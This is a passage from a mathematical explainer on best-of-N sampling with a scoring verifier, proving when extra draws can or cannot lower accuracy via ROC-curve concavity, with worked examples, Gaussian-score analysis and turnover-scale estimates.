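For example, suppose five answers have different scores, and only those with the second- and third-highest scores are correct. For N = 2, the top four answers are selected with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the estimate is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. It falls to 0.4 for N = 3 and 0.2 for N = 4. For N = 5 it is 0, because the only possible batch includes the top-scoring answer, which is wrong.

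If the pool is a random sample from the generator, averaging over batches of different answers gives an unbiased estimate, because each batch is a genuine best-of-N batch. If the 100 answers in the worked example were such a sample, the two methods would barely differ at N = 2, with 0.631 for different answers and 0.630 for the integral. At N = 16, they would give 0.480 and 0.493, respectively.

Neither method reliably estimates the limit from a small pool with fine-grained scores. The estimated limit depends only on the highest-scoring answer, however many others we have graded. The integral formula gives a limit of 1 if that answer is correct, because the plotted ROC curve then starts with a vertical step, and 0 if it is wrong, because the curve then starts with a horizontal step. Estimates for N close to n also depend on the few answers at the top of the pool, so the pool has to be much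 larger than the batch size we want to study.

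## Why accuracy cannot fall when the ROC curve is concave

Suppose the verifier's ROC curve for a question is concave. Dorner and colleagues proved that in this case

A_(N+1) ≥ A_N for every N ≥ 1.

A concave ROC curve means that local precision never falls as the score rises, and every proof of the theorem relies on this fact. We give three proofs. One explains why selecting by score is the right thing to do, another explains how much an extra draw adds, and the third explains which accuracy curves are possible.

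### Choosing the best option in the batch

Suppose we have drawn N answers and can see their scores, but not whether they are correct. Each answer is correct with a probability equal to the local precision at its score, whatever the other scores are. We are therefore choosing among N answers with known probabilities of being correct.

If local precision never falls as the score rises, the answer with the highest score also has the highest local precision. A_N is then the expected value of the largest of N local precisions. Another draw can only raise that maximum or leave it unchanged, so A_N cannot fall as N grows, which proves the theorem.

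It also shows that best-of-N is the best rule that uses only the scores in this case. Any other such rule would sometimes pick an answer with a lower local precision than best-of-N does, and never one with a higher local precision.

The verifier in the worked example does not meet the condition, because its middle-scoring answers are the most reliable. But we can make it meet the condition by changing the order of the scores and nothing else. We rank the levels by local precision: low (0.2), then high (0.4), then middle (0.9). The shares of answers at or below each level in this order are 0.5, 0.6 and 1, so the formula from the previous section gives

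A_N = 0.2 × 0.5^N + 0.4 × (0.6^N − 0.5^N) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.6^N) = 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.5^N − 0.5 × 0.6^N.

| N | A_N, original order | A_N, re-ranked | Gain from the next draw, re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.097 |
| 3 | 0.677 | 0.767 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.684 | 0.823 | 0.032 |
| 8 | 0.612 | 0.891 | 0.004 |
| 16 | 0.493 | 0.900 | below 0.001 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.900 | 0 |

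The two orders differ by only 4 percentage points at N = 2 but by 41 points at N = 16, although the answers and the scores are the same. (In practice, we could only re-rank like this if we knew the local precisions. Learning them for a single question takes graded answers to that question, and by then we would probably have a correct one.)

The guarantee applies to the probability of a correct answer, so an extra draw can still replace a correct answer with a wrong one in a particular batch. With the re-ranked scores, a second draw does this 4% of the time and replaces a wrong answer with a correct one 21% of the time. The difference is the 17-point gain in the table. The theorem guarantees only that this difference is never negative.

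### What one extra draw adds

The second proof calculates the gain. We number the levels from 1 (lowest) to B (highest) and write c_b for the local precision at level b. As before, R_b is the share of answers at level b or below, and

A_N = Σ_b (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) × c_b.

Each R_b^N below the top appears twice in this sum, once multiplied by c_b and once by −c_(b+1). For the top level, R_B = 1. Collecting the terms gives

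A_N = c_B − Σ_(b<B) (c_(b+1) − c_b) × R_b^N.

We now subtract A_N from the same expression for N + 1:

A_(N+1) − A_N = Σ_(b<B) (c_(b+1) − c_b) × R_b^N × (1 − R_b).

We call this the increment formula. It has one term for each boundary between neighboring levels. The first factor of each term is the rise in local precision across that boundary, and the other two factors are never negative. If local precision never falls, every term is at least zero, and so is the gain.

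Gui and colleagues published the version for continuous scores and explained why the weights take this form. A new answer changes the outcome only if it scores higher than the current best answer, and it then adds every rise in local precision between that answer's score and its own. The new answer crosses a given boundary if the first N answers are all at or below it, which has probability R^N, and the new answer is above it, which has probability 1 − R.

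For the second draw in the re-ranked example, the boundary between local precisions 0.2 and 0.4 contributes 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The boundary between 0.4 and 0.9 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12. Together they give the gain of 0.17.

The weight R^N × (1 − R) is largest at R = N/(N + 1). The effect of the second draw on accuracy therefore depends mostly on how local precision changes around the median score, while the effect of the seventeenth depends mostly on changes around the 94th percentile. If local precision is flat near the top, late draws add almost nothing to accuracy.

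Gui and colleagues also derived a version for batches drawn from a finite pool of graded answers. Its weights are also never negative, so the estimated accuracy can fall only if correctness falls somewhere as we go up the ranks, with tied answers each assigned the average correctness of their tied group.

Without ties, though, each rank holds a single answer that is either correct or wrong, so nearly every pool has such a fall. The pool of five in the previous section is an example, and its falling estimates could easily arise by chance even if the true curve were concave. A decline computed from one small pool is therefore weak evidence of a fault, as is a jagged ROC plot.

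### Gains shrink with every sample

Each extra draw multiplies every term in the increment formula by its factor R_b, which is below 1. If the ROC curve is concave, all the terms are non-negative, so each draw adds less accuracy than the one before.

We can also see this from the expected maximum. The gain from a new draw is the average amount by which its local precision exceeds the best so far, counting zero when it does not. The best so far never goes down, so the average gain cannot grow as we add draws. Watt (2021), in *Concavity and Convexity of Order Statistics in Sample Size*, describes it as well known that the expected maximum of n independent draws is a non-decreasing, concave function of n, whatever the distribution. The paper's formula for the gain, an integral of F^n × (1 − F) where F is the cumulative distribution function, is the increment formula for a continuous variable.

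If the exact accuracy curve for a question falls anywhere, or if some draw adds more accuracy than the previous one did, the ROC curve for that question is not concave. The converse fails, because with some non-concave ROC curves accuracy also never falls and each draw adds less than the one before.

The second draw adds the most accuracy when the ROC curve is concave. That gain depends only on the AUROC and π, so these two numbers limit what any later draw can add. If the second draw adds 1 percentage point, the next 14 draws together add at most 14 percentage points.

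Accuracy also cannot level off and then rise again. If local precision rises at any boundary, that boundary adds a positive amount to the gain at every N. The diagonal is the only concave ROC curve with zero gain at some N, and its gain is zero at every N.

Many plots put N on a logarithmic axis, which makes them easy to misread. With a perfect verifier and a hard question with π = 0.01, accuracy at N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 is 0.010, 0.020, 0.039, 0.077 and 0.149. Each doubling adds nearly twice as much accuracy as the last, so the curve bends upward on a logarithmic axis. But each doubling uses twice as many extra draws as the one before. The gain per draw falls from 0.0099 in the first doubling to 0.0089 in the fourth, as it should for a concave ROC curve.

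### The published proof

The proof by Dorner and colleagues is longer, but it tells us exactly which accuracy curves a concave ROC curve can produce.

The argument starts from ψ(F), the share of all answers that score below the threshold with false positive rate F. Its inverse, ψ⁻¹(a), is the false positive rate of the threshold that has a share a of all answers below it. This rate falls from 1 at a = 0 to 0 at a = 1. If the ROC curve is concave, ψ⁻¹ is convex, so it falls steeply at first and then more gently.

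For N ≥ 2, Dorner and colleagues rewrite the integral formula as

A_N = 1 − (1 − π) × N(N − 1) × ∫ψ⁻¹(a) × a^(N−2) da,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and ψ⁻¹ stays at 0 once it has reached 0. The original formula contained ψ raised to a power. In the new one, ψ⁻¹ appears without a power, so we can split it into simple pieces, compute the integral for each piece and add up the results.

The pieces are "hinge" functions. A hinge at x falls in a straight line from 1 at a = 0 to 0 at a = x, and then stays at 0. Its integral against a^(N−2) is x^(N−1)/(N(N − 1)), which cancels the factor N(N − 1) in front. If the ROC curve consists of straight pieces, ψ⁻¹ is a weighted average of hinges located at its own kinks. With weights w_i and hinges at x_i, the formula becomes

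A_N = 1 − (1 − π) × Σ_i w_i × x_i^(N−1).

No x_i is larger than 1, so none of the powers grows with N, and A_N cannot fall.

The weights w_i divide the error of a single draw, 1 − π, into parts, and each extra draw multiplies part i by x_i. A part with x_i = 1 never shrinks, so it determines the limit.

In the re-ranked example, the hinges are at 0.5, 0.6 and 1, with weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Half of all single draws are wrong. With each additional draw, one fifth of that error is halved, three fifths is multiplied by 0.6, and the last fifth stays constant. As the number of draws grows, the error approaches 0.1 and the accuracy approaches 0.9.

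We can match these weights to the increment formula. The hinges are at the shares R_b, and the weight at R_b for a boundary below the top is

w_b = R_b × (c_(b+1) − c_b)/(1 − π).

The weight at x = 1 is (1 − c_B)/(1 − π). The proof requires concavity because a drop in local precision would make one of the weights negative, and part of the error would then grow as N increases.

The weights have to satisfy two conditions. They add up to 1, because A_1 must equal π, and

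Σ_i w_i/x_i ≤ 1/(1 − π).

With the weights above, the sum on the left of the second condition equals (1 − c_1)/(1 − π), where c_1 is the local precision at the lowest level. The condition is therefore equivalent to c_1 ≥ 0, which always holds because c_1 is a precision. In the re-ranked example, the sum is 1.6 and the bound is 2.

Without this condition, the formula would allow impossible verifiers. For π = 0.5, a single hinge at x = 0.1 would give A_2 = 0.95, but at least one of two answers is correct with probability only 0.75. A perfect verifier has its single hinge at x = 1 − π, which meets the bound exactly. For scores unrelated to correctness, the only hinge is at x = 1, and accuracy stays at π.

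Dorner and colleagues also prove the converse, that any weights and hinges that meet the conditions correspond to some verifier with a concave ROC curve. So the formula describes exactly the accuracy curves that such verifiers can produce.

We can extend the result from ROC curves made of straight pieces to smooth ones by approximation. We pick finitely many points on ψ⁻¹ and join them with straight lines. The new function is still convex, and with enough points we can make the area δ between it and the original as small as we like. For a fixed N, replacing the original with this approximation changes the gain A_(N+1) − A_N by at most 2N(N + 1)δ. The gain is non-negative for the approximation, so for the original curve it is at least −2N(N + 1)δ. Since this holds for every δ above 0, the gain cannot be negative.

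(The rewritten integral only covers N ≥ 2. The step from one draw to two follows from the AUROC, because a concave ROC curve never goes below the diagonal and its AUROC is therefore at least 0.5.)

### What the proofs assume

All three proofs use the formula for A_N or the reasoning behind it, so they need the same conditions.

The answers must be independent draws from the same generator with the same prompt and settings. Suppose generator X is right 90% of the time, generator Y is right 50% of the time, and the verifier gives every answer the same score. Both ROC curves are the diagonal, which is concave. But if we add a draw from Y to one draw from X and break the tie at random, accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. It falls because an answer from X is more likely to be correct than an answer from Y with the same score, and we select using only the score. Letting the model revise its earlier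 attempts also breaks the condition, because the draws are no longer independent.

The independence assumption applies to a fixed question. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* explicitly assumes that candidates are independent *given the task*. Answers to a hard question tend to be wrong together, but the question's low π already accounts for this.

An answer's score must not depend on the other answers in the batch. Majority voting breaks this condition because it scores an answer by how many others agree with it. If the generator gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote is correct with probability 0.40 for one draw, 0.35 for three and 0.27 for nine. A language model that judges answers side by side can also break the condition, since adding an answer may change how it ranks the others.

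Finally, the verifier must stay the same as N grows. Suppose we can compute only 80 scores. If we average five scores per answer, as Dorner and colleagues sometimes did, we can score 16 answers. Drawing 80 answers instead would leave one score for each, so the ROC curve would change along with N. The theorem compares different values of N for the same curve, so it does not cover this trade-off.

The result still holds if the judge's scores vary from run to run, provided the random variation is independent across answers. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) point out in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* that keeping the first of the tied answers gives the same accuracy as breaking ties at random, because answers with equal scores are equally likely to be correct. But breaking ties by length, for example, amounts to using a finer score with a different ROC curve.

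### Answers that are better or worse rather than right or wrong

In many tasks, such as summarizing or giving advice, answers range from useless to excellent, so they don't divide into correct and wrong groups from which to draw an ROC curve. Gui and colleagues show a counterpart of the theorem for these tasks. If the expected quality of an answer, given its score, never falls as the score rises, then the expected quality of the answer that best-of-N returns never falls as N grows.

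The proofs also apply, with almost no changes, to answers with numerical quality. We replace local precision with expected quality given the score, so the highest-scoring answer is the one with the highest expected quality. The increment formula stays the same, except that c_b is the expected quality at level b. Right-or-wrong answers are the special case where quality is either 1 or 0.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) also study graded quality in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They list steady improvement as one of four patterns that true quality can follow as N grows, so the condition on expected quality may not hold.

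Gui and colleagues give one case where it does hold. Suppose the score equals the true quality plus random noise that is independent of the quality. If the noise density is log-concave, meaning its logarithm is concave, then expected quality never falls as the score rises, however quality is distributed among the answers. The normal and Laplace distributions are both log-concave. In simulations with normal noise, quality never declined up to N = 512 at any of the six noise levels tested, as the theorem implies.

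Log-concavity is the weakest possible requirement on the noise. Gui and colleagues show that for any noise density that is not log-concave, there are two quality levels for which a higher score sometimes means lower expected quality. Their proof covers positive densities whose logarithm is reasonably smooth. The argument also assumes that the noise is independent of answer quality, so it doesn't cover a reward model that makes larger errors on bad answers than on good ones, even if all its errors are normally distributed.

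Drawing more samples can raise average quality while also raising the risk of a terrible answer. Suppose middle-scoring answers always have quality 6, while high-scoring answers have quality 10 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest. High-scoring answers have an expected quality of 8, so drawing more samples raises expected quality, but it also raises the chance of returning an answer with quality 0. Someone who mainly wants to avoid terrible answers can instead count an answer as correct if its quality is at least, say, 5, and check whether the ROC curve for that cutoff is concave. Independent log-concave noise rules out this problem because the proof by Gui and colleagues then applies to every such cutoff.

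### Never falling is a weak promise

A concave ROC curve does not guarantee that extra samples help much. For example, a set of tests that passes 55% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones has a concave curve. At π = 0.5, best-of-N accuracy with these tests is 0.55 − 0.1 × 0.5^N, so even an unlimited number of draws adds only 5 percentage points.

The ceiling can also be low. For the hard question in the first section, the verifier's ROC curve is concave and accuracy rises with every draw, but only toward about 16%. Local precision at the top score sets the ceiling, and concavity requires only that it be at least as high there as at other scores.

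Drawing more samples also takes more money and time, usually in proportion to N, while the gains shrink. One measure of the gains is the winner's rank, meaning the share of the generator's answers that score below it. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that the winner's average rank is exactly N/(N + 1) when scores do not tie. Going from one draw to two therefore raises it from 0.50 to 0.67, while going from 16 to 32 raises it only from 0.94 to 0.97.

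Real accuracy curves often flatten early as well. Sarkar and Baichoo examined 185 sets of scored answers to benchmark questions. In the median set, accuracy averaged over the whole benchmark was within 1/32, or about 3 percentage points, of its best value by N = 10. Single questions vary widely, and on one benchmark their accuracy curves ranged from 0 to 1.

Shrinking gains make it easy to decide when to stop. Suppose a correct answer is worth a dollar and each draw costs two cents. In the re-ranked example, the fifth draw adds 3.2 percentage points of accuracy, worth 3.2 cents, but the sixth adds only 1.9 points, which is less than its cost. Every later draw adds even less, so five is the best fixed number of draws. Watt makes a similar argument about a seller who pays to attract bidders to an auction. If the seller's expected profit is concave in the number of bidders, the seller can add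 them one at a time and stop when the next one isn't worth the cost, because no later bidder would add more.

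## How a non-concave ROC curve makes accuracy fall, dip or keep rising

The guarantee that extra draws never hurt relies on a concave ROC curve. Without one, extra draws may still help at every N. They may also help for a while and then hurt, or hurt first and help later. We can find out which from the increment formula, which holds for any ROC curve:

A_(N+1) − A_N = Σ_(b<B) (c_(b+1) − c_b) × R_b^N × (1 − R_b).

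Here c_b is the local precision at score level b, and R_b is the share of answers at that level or below. A drop in local precision makes the term for that boundary negative, but accuracy falls only if the drop outweighs all the rises at some N. The weights R_b^N × (1 − R_b) determine whether it does. A concave ROC curve is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, to guarantee that drawing more samples never lowers accuracy.

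### The first step and the long run

As we saw earlier, the second draw helps exactly when the AUROC is above 0.5, wherever the drops are.

As N grows, all the weights shrink, but those with a larger R_b shrink more slowly. Let R* be the share at the highest boundary where local precision changes. Every other boundary where it changes has a smaller share, so with each draw its term shrinks by a factor R_b/R* relative to the term at R*. For large enough N, the term at R* outweighs all the others combined, so accuracy eventually falls if and only if the highest change in local precision is a drop. On the ROC curve, this change is the first kink to the right of the origin, and a drop means the curve gets steeper there.

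In the running example, local precision rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and then drops to 0.4. The gain from another draw is

0.35 × 0.5^N − 0.05 × 0.9^N.

This is negative when 1.8^N exceeds 7, which is true from N = 4 on. Accuracy therefore peaks at N = 4, as in the earlier table.

Making the bad top level rarer makes accuracy decline much more slowly, but the decline still starts early. Suppose only one answer in 1,000 scores high, 49.9% score middle, and the local precisions stay the same. The top level is now a hundred times rarer, but accuracy still peaks as early as N = 10. It then falls slowly from 0.894 at the peak to 0.884 at N = 32 and 0.852 at N = 100, although the limit is still 0.4.

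(The argument also works for continuous scores if local precision keeps moving in one direction near the top of the range.)

### How often accuracy can change direction

Between the first step and the long run, accuracy changes direction no more often than local precision does as the score rises. Gui and colleagues proved this with Descartes' rule of signs, which limits how many positive roots a polynomial can have and extends to sums of exponentials such as our gain. If we order the terms by R_b and ignore zero coefficients, the sum has at most as many zeros as its coefficients have sign changes.

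The proof is short:

1. Replace N by a real number t. The gain is then a sum of terms a_b × R_b^t, where a_b has the sign of the change in local precision at boundary b.
2. If all the coefficients a_b have the same sign, the sum is never zero.
3. Otherwise, find two neighboring terms with opposite signs, pick a number r between their shares, and divide the whole sum by r^t. Since r^t is positive, this doesn't move any zeros.
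4. Differentiate with respect to t. This multiplies each coefficient by ln(R_b/r), which is negative for shares below r and positive for shares above it. All the signs below r flip, so the sign change at r disappears and the others remain.
5. By Rolle's theorem, the derivative of a smooth function is zero somewhere between any two zeros of the function. The sum therefore has at most one more zero than its derivative, which has one sign change fewer. Repeating the argument uses up the sign changes one at a time.

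*Contrastive Moments* (2023) uses this argument for a continuous version of the rule. *Gårding's Theorem for Posynomials* (2026) has a variant that removes one term at a time.

A pass/fail verifier has one boundary, so its accuracy never changes direction, while a judge that gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10 has ten boundaries, so its accuracy can change direction at most nine times.

If local precision changes direction just once, the AUROC and the direction of the change at the top determine the whole pattern:

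| Local precision, from low scores to high | AUROC above 0.5 | AUROC below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises, then drops | Accuracy rises, then falls | Accuracy falls at every step |
| Drops, then rises | Accuracy never falls | Accuracy falls, then rises |

For example, if local precision drops and then rises, the gain can change sign only once, from negative to positive. So if the second draw helps, no later draw can hurt.

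Khalaf and colleagues call a rise followed by a fall "reward hacking" and a fall followed by a rise "reward grokking". They call the other two patterns "monotonic improvement" and "immediate decline".

### A harmless dent and a temporary one

The running example belongs in the top left cell of the table. For the bottom row, we need verifiers whose local precision drops between low and middle scores and then rises.

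Suppose first that 20% of answers score low, 40% middle and 40% high, with local precisions of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9. The base accuracy is 0.52. From left to right, the slopes of the ROC curve are about 8.3, 0.23 and 0.62. The curve gets steeper at the end, so it isn't concave. The gain is

0.28 × 0.6^N − 0.16 × 0.2^N,

which is positive for every N. The drop does little damage because it is small and because best-of-N returns a low-scoring answer only if the whole batch scores low. Even if every low-scoring answer were correct, which would make the drop four times as large, accuracy would never fall.

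Now suppose that 50% of answers score low, 40% middle and 10% high, with local precisions of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9. A verifier might behave like this if it gave low scores to terse answers, most of which are correct, and middle scores to a common mistake with a convincing explanation. The drop is now 0.6 instead of 0.2 and lies right at the median, where it does the most harm to the second draw. The AUROC is only 0.34. The gain is

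0.08 × 0.9^N − 0.3 × 0.5^N,

which is negative for N = 1 and N = 2 and positive afterwards.

| N | Running example | Harmless dent | Temporary dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.520 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.630 | 0.656 | 0.402 |
| 3 | 0.677 | 0.750 | 0.392 |
| 4 | 0.684 | 0.810 | 0.413 |
| 8 | 0.612 | 0.888 | 0.558 |
| 16 | 0.493 | 0.900 | 0.752 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

With the last verifier, accuracy first exceeds that of a single draw at N = 6, and by N = 16 it is 27 percentage points higher. Someone who tested this verifier with only two or three samples per question would conclude that it does harm.

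If we let N take any real value, the gain in each of the three examples is zero at exactly one point. This turning point is at about N = 3.3 in the running example, 2.2 for the temporary dip and −0.5 for the harmless dent. We never see the last one because it comes before the first draw.

With the harmless dent, each draw adds less than the one before (0.136, 0.094, 0.059 and so on), as with a concave ROC curve.

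### Accuracy can turn more than once

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that rules out more complicated patterns. According to the theorem, the average true quality of the returned answer either moves in one direction as N grows or has a single turning point, and this holds for any bounded measure of quality. That is too strong, as an example with four score levels shows:

| Score | Share of answers | Local precision |
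|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| High | 9.9% | 0.1 |
| Middle | 40% | 0.8 |
| Low | 50% | 0.3 |

Accuracy rises from 0.481 for a single draw to 0.550 at N = 3. It then falls to 0.141 at N = 43, because most batches of that size contain a high-scoring answer but few contain a very high-scoring one. After that it rises toward 0.9, but doesn't return to 0.550 until N = 827.

Local precision changes direction twice in this example, and so does accuracy. The theorem's conclusion does hold if local precision changes direction at most once. That may often be a reasonable assumption, but we should check it before treating the first peak in accuracy as the highest.

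### Gaussian scores

Many analyses assume that the scores of correct and wrong answers each follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution. Let the correct answers have mean μc and standard deviation σc, and the wrong ones μw and σw. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio at score s is then

ln L(s) = ln(σw/σc) + (s − μw)²/(2σw²) − (s − μc)²/(2σc²).

If the standard deviations are equal, the s² terms cancel and ln L is a straight line. It slopes upward if correct answers have the higher mean, which makes the ROC curve concave. If the standard deviations differ, ln L is a parabola. It then changes direction at

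s* = (μc σw² − μw σc²)/(σw² − σc²),

and the ROC curve is not concave. Gneiting and Vogel describe this restriction to equal variances as well known. Gaussian scores are unbounded, so however far out s* is, some answers will score beyond it.

Local precision moves in the same direction as L, so it also changes direction exactly once. The two-by-two table therefore covers every case with unequal variances, and we only need to know whether the AUROC is above 0.5 and which group varies more. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio* proves that, for two Gaussians, the AUROC is above 0.5 exactly when correct answers have the higher mean.

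**If the scores of wrong answers vary more,** the parabola opens downward. With means of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, s* = 2.25/1.25 = 1.8. Above 1.8, a higher score makes an answer less likely to be correct. At π = 0.5, local precision is 0.48 at a score of 0, peaks at 0.69 at 1.8, then falls to 0.60 at 3, 0.37 at 4 and 0.12 at 5. A score of 5 is 4 standard deviations above the mean for correct answers but only 3.3 above the mean for wrong ones, so it is much more likely to come from a wrong answer.

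About 16% of answers score above 1.8. They correspond to the non-concave part of the ROC curve, from the origin to (0.115, 0.212). The curve has zero slope at the origin, so A_N approaches 0 as N grows.

**If correct answers vary more,** the parabola opens upward. Swapping the two standard deviations moves the turning point to −0.8, where local precision is now lowest. The new ROC curve is the old one reflected across the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0), so its non-concave stretch is at the top right, from F = 0.79 to F = 1. With this verifier, answers with very low scores are surprisingly reliable, and best-of-N doesn't use that information. This hardly matters, because best-of-N returns one of these answers only if the whole batch scores that low.

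Both verifiers have an AUROC of 0.71. At π = 0.5, numerical integration gives the following accuracies:

| N | Wrong answers vary more | Correct answers vary more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| 4 | 0.645 | 0.733 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.773 |
| 8 | 0.640 | 0.849 |
| 16 | 0.608 | 0.930 |
| 64 | 0.499 | 0.991 |
| 256 | 0.355 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 |

If the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of correct answers, accuracy peaks at N = 5 and falls back to that of a single draw by N = 64. It then approaches its limit of 0 slowly and is still about 0.21 at N = 1,024. If the scores of correct answers vary more, accuracy never falls, even though the ROC curve is just as far from concave.

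Gui and colleagues prove a version of this result for graded quality. Suppose each answer's score s is its true quality plus Gaussian noise whose variance depends on that quality. As N grows, the quality of the returned answer approaches the level with the largest noise variance. This holds however much the answers differ in quality, because the variance affects the s² term of the log-likelihood, while quality affects only the terms that grow more slowly at extreme scores.

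They also simulated this kind of noise. In the six settings where the noise was largest for good answers, quality was still highest at N = 512, the largest N they tried. When the noise was largest for bad answers, quality clearly fell in four of the six settings, and in the worst of them it ended up lower than that of a randomly chosen answer.

### Which tail wins

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) reaches similar conclusions without using the ROC curve. The paper compares the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring wrong one, because best-of-N returns whichever scores higher. When N is large, about πN of the answers are correct and (1 − π)N are wrong. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the maximum of many draws, describes how each group's top score grows with N.

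As N grows, accuracy approaches 1 if the top correct score pulls away from the top wrong score, and 0 if the top wrong score pulls away. If neither pulls away, which Yano and colleagues call the critical case, accuracy approaches some value in between.

With Gaussian scores, the highest of n draws grows roughly like μ + σ√(2 ln n), so the group with the larger standard deviation eventually produces the top score, whatever the means are. The means determine which group eventually does so only if the standard deviations are equal.

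Yano and colleagues combine the long run with the first step, from one draw to two, and get four phases. The first step depends on whether a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time, which is the AUROC condition again. The dominant tail depends on the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. The four phases therefore correspond to the following ROC curves:

| Phase | Gaussian scores | AUROC | ROC curve at the origin | Accuracy as N grows |
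|---|---|---|---|---|
| iA | μc > μw, σc > σw | Above 0.5 | Vertical | Rises toward 1 |
| iB | μc < μw, σc > σw | Below 0.5 | Vertical | Falls, then rises toward 1 |
| iiA | μc > μw, σc < σw | Above 0.5 | Flat | Rises, then falls toward 0 |
| iiB | μc < μw, σc < σw | Below 0.5 | Flat | Falls toward 0 |

(Scores with equal standard deviations and μc > μw also belong to phase iA, and they are the only ones with a concave ROC curve.)

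Yano and colleagues simulated Gaussian scores for all four phases, with base accuracies from 0.05 to 0.5, and accuracy followed the expected pattern in every case. They also found that real reward models' scores often vary more for wrong answers than for correct ones.

The phases describe Gaussian scores completely because local precision changes direction only once. For other scores, the first step and the limit don't determine how accuracy changes in between. In the four-level example, the second draw raises accuracy and the limit is 0.9, but accuracy falls to 0.141 before approaching that limit.

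Even when accuracy rises toward 1, it can need far more draws to get there than with a perfect verifier. Yano and colleagues show that for Gaussian scores the error shrinks roughly as a power of N rather than exponentially. In the example where the scores of correct answers vary more, best-of-16 is wrong 7% of the time. With a perfect verifier, it would be wrong only when all 16 answers are wrong, about once in 65,000 batches.

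### Limits between 0 and 1

Yano and colleagues expect the critical case to be very rare in practice. For Gaussian scores, it requires correct and wrong answers to have exactly the same distribution. But their theory assumes continuous scores. If a verifier has only a few score levels, accuracy normally approaches a limit between 0 and 1, because the top level usually contains both correct and wrong answers. All the examples with discrete scores in this section have such a limit.

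The critical case can also arise with continuous scores. Suppose the means are still 1 and 0, but both groups follow a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off like e^(−s) at high scores. For every score above 1, the likelihood ratio is e^(−(s−1))/e^(−s) = e, or about 2.7. The ROC curve therefore starts as a straight line with this slope, and at π = 0.5 accuracy approaches e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. Because the curve is concave, accuracy never falls as N grows.

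With heavier tails, the likelihood ratio approaches 1. Gui and colleagues show this for scores that equal the true quality plus independent noise, such as Student-t noise. An extremely high score then comes almost entirely from the noise and contains hardly any information about the answer. For right-or-wrong answers, best-of-N accuracy approaches the base accuracy π, so any gain from extra draws is eventually lost. This happens even though the noise has the same distribution for correct and wrong answers.

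Whether we would notice the decline depends on how heavy the tails are. Gui and colleagues tested Student-t noise with various degrees of freedom, where fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality had peaked and started to fall by N = 512 in every setting. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at N = 512, although it must eventually fall.

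### The turnover scale

For phase iiA, where accuracy rises and then falls, Yano and colleagues estimate when the top wrong score catches up with the top correct one. They set the two approximate maxima equal:

μc + σc√(2 ln n) = μw + σw√(2 ln n).

Solving for n gives the turnover scale

n* = exp((μc − μw)²/(2(σw − σc)²)).

In our example, the difference in means is 1 and the difference in standard deviations is 0.5, so n* = e² ≈ 7.4.

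The ratio in this formula is also known in medical statistics. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters for simulating multireader multicase confidence-of-disease rating* defines the mean-to-sigma ratio as q = (μc − μw)/(σc − σw), with sick patients in place of correct answers and healthy ones in place of wrong answers. The turnover scale is exp(q²/2), and the ROC curve crosses the diagonal at F = Φ(q), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In our example, q = −2, so the curve is below the diagonal up to F = 0.023 and above it for larger F.

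The same paper cites a q of about 4 as typical of many studies, and treats the curve as noticeably improper only if q is between −2 and 2. A positive q means that the positive cases vary more than the negative ones, which puts the non-concave stretch at the harmless end of the curve.

Yano and colleagues point out that the turnover scale is a leading-order estimate of the best N, not the exact value. It matched the best N well in their simulations and is fairly close in our example, where the exact best N is 5 at π = 0.5 and 7 at π = 0.1. The turnover scale is the same in both cases because its formula does not include π.

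The turnover scale matches the accuracy peak much less closely when the standard deviations are closer together. If we lower σw from 1.5 to 1.25, q becomes −4 and the turnover scale rises from 7 to about 3,000. But at π = 0.5, accuracy peaks at 0.742 around N = 30 and falls to 0.712 by N = 256. Someone who used the turnover scale as a sample budget here would draw about a hundred times too many samples, and accuracy would be only about 0.63.

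The mismatch has two causes. First, accuracy starts to fall well before the two top scores meet. At π = 0.5, they meet only when accuracy is back to about one half, which happens near N = 64 in our original example. Second, √(2 ln n) overstates the maximum of a small sample, which makes the estimated meeting point too early. For seven draws it gives 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, while the true average is 1.35. The two errors happen to nearly cancel in the original example, but not with σw = 1.25.

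The increment formula suggests a better rule of thumb. Its weights are largest near R = N/(N + 1), so extra draws should start to hurt when the top 1/N of answers lies mostly beyond the peak in local precision. The best N should then be roughly 1 divided by the share of answers that score above the peak:

| σw | π | Share of answers above the peak | 1 / share | Turnover scale | Best N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
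| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.163 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 39 | about 3,000 | about 30 |

The rule is approximate, and using it requires knowing where local precision peaks. But it shows that a non-concave stretch containing only 2.5% of the answers can start to lower accuracy at about 30 draws. This ROC curve would be hard to tell from a concave one by eye, since it crosses the diagonal at a false positive rate of 0.00003.

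## Why a test-set average or a pooled ROC curve can mislead

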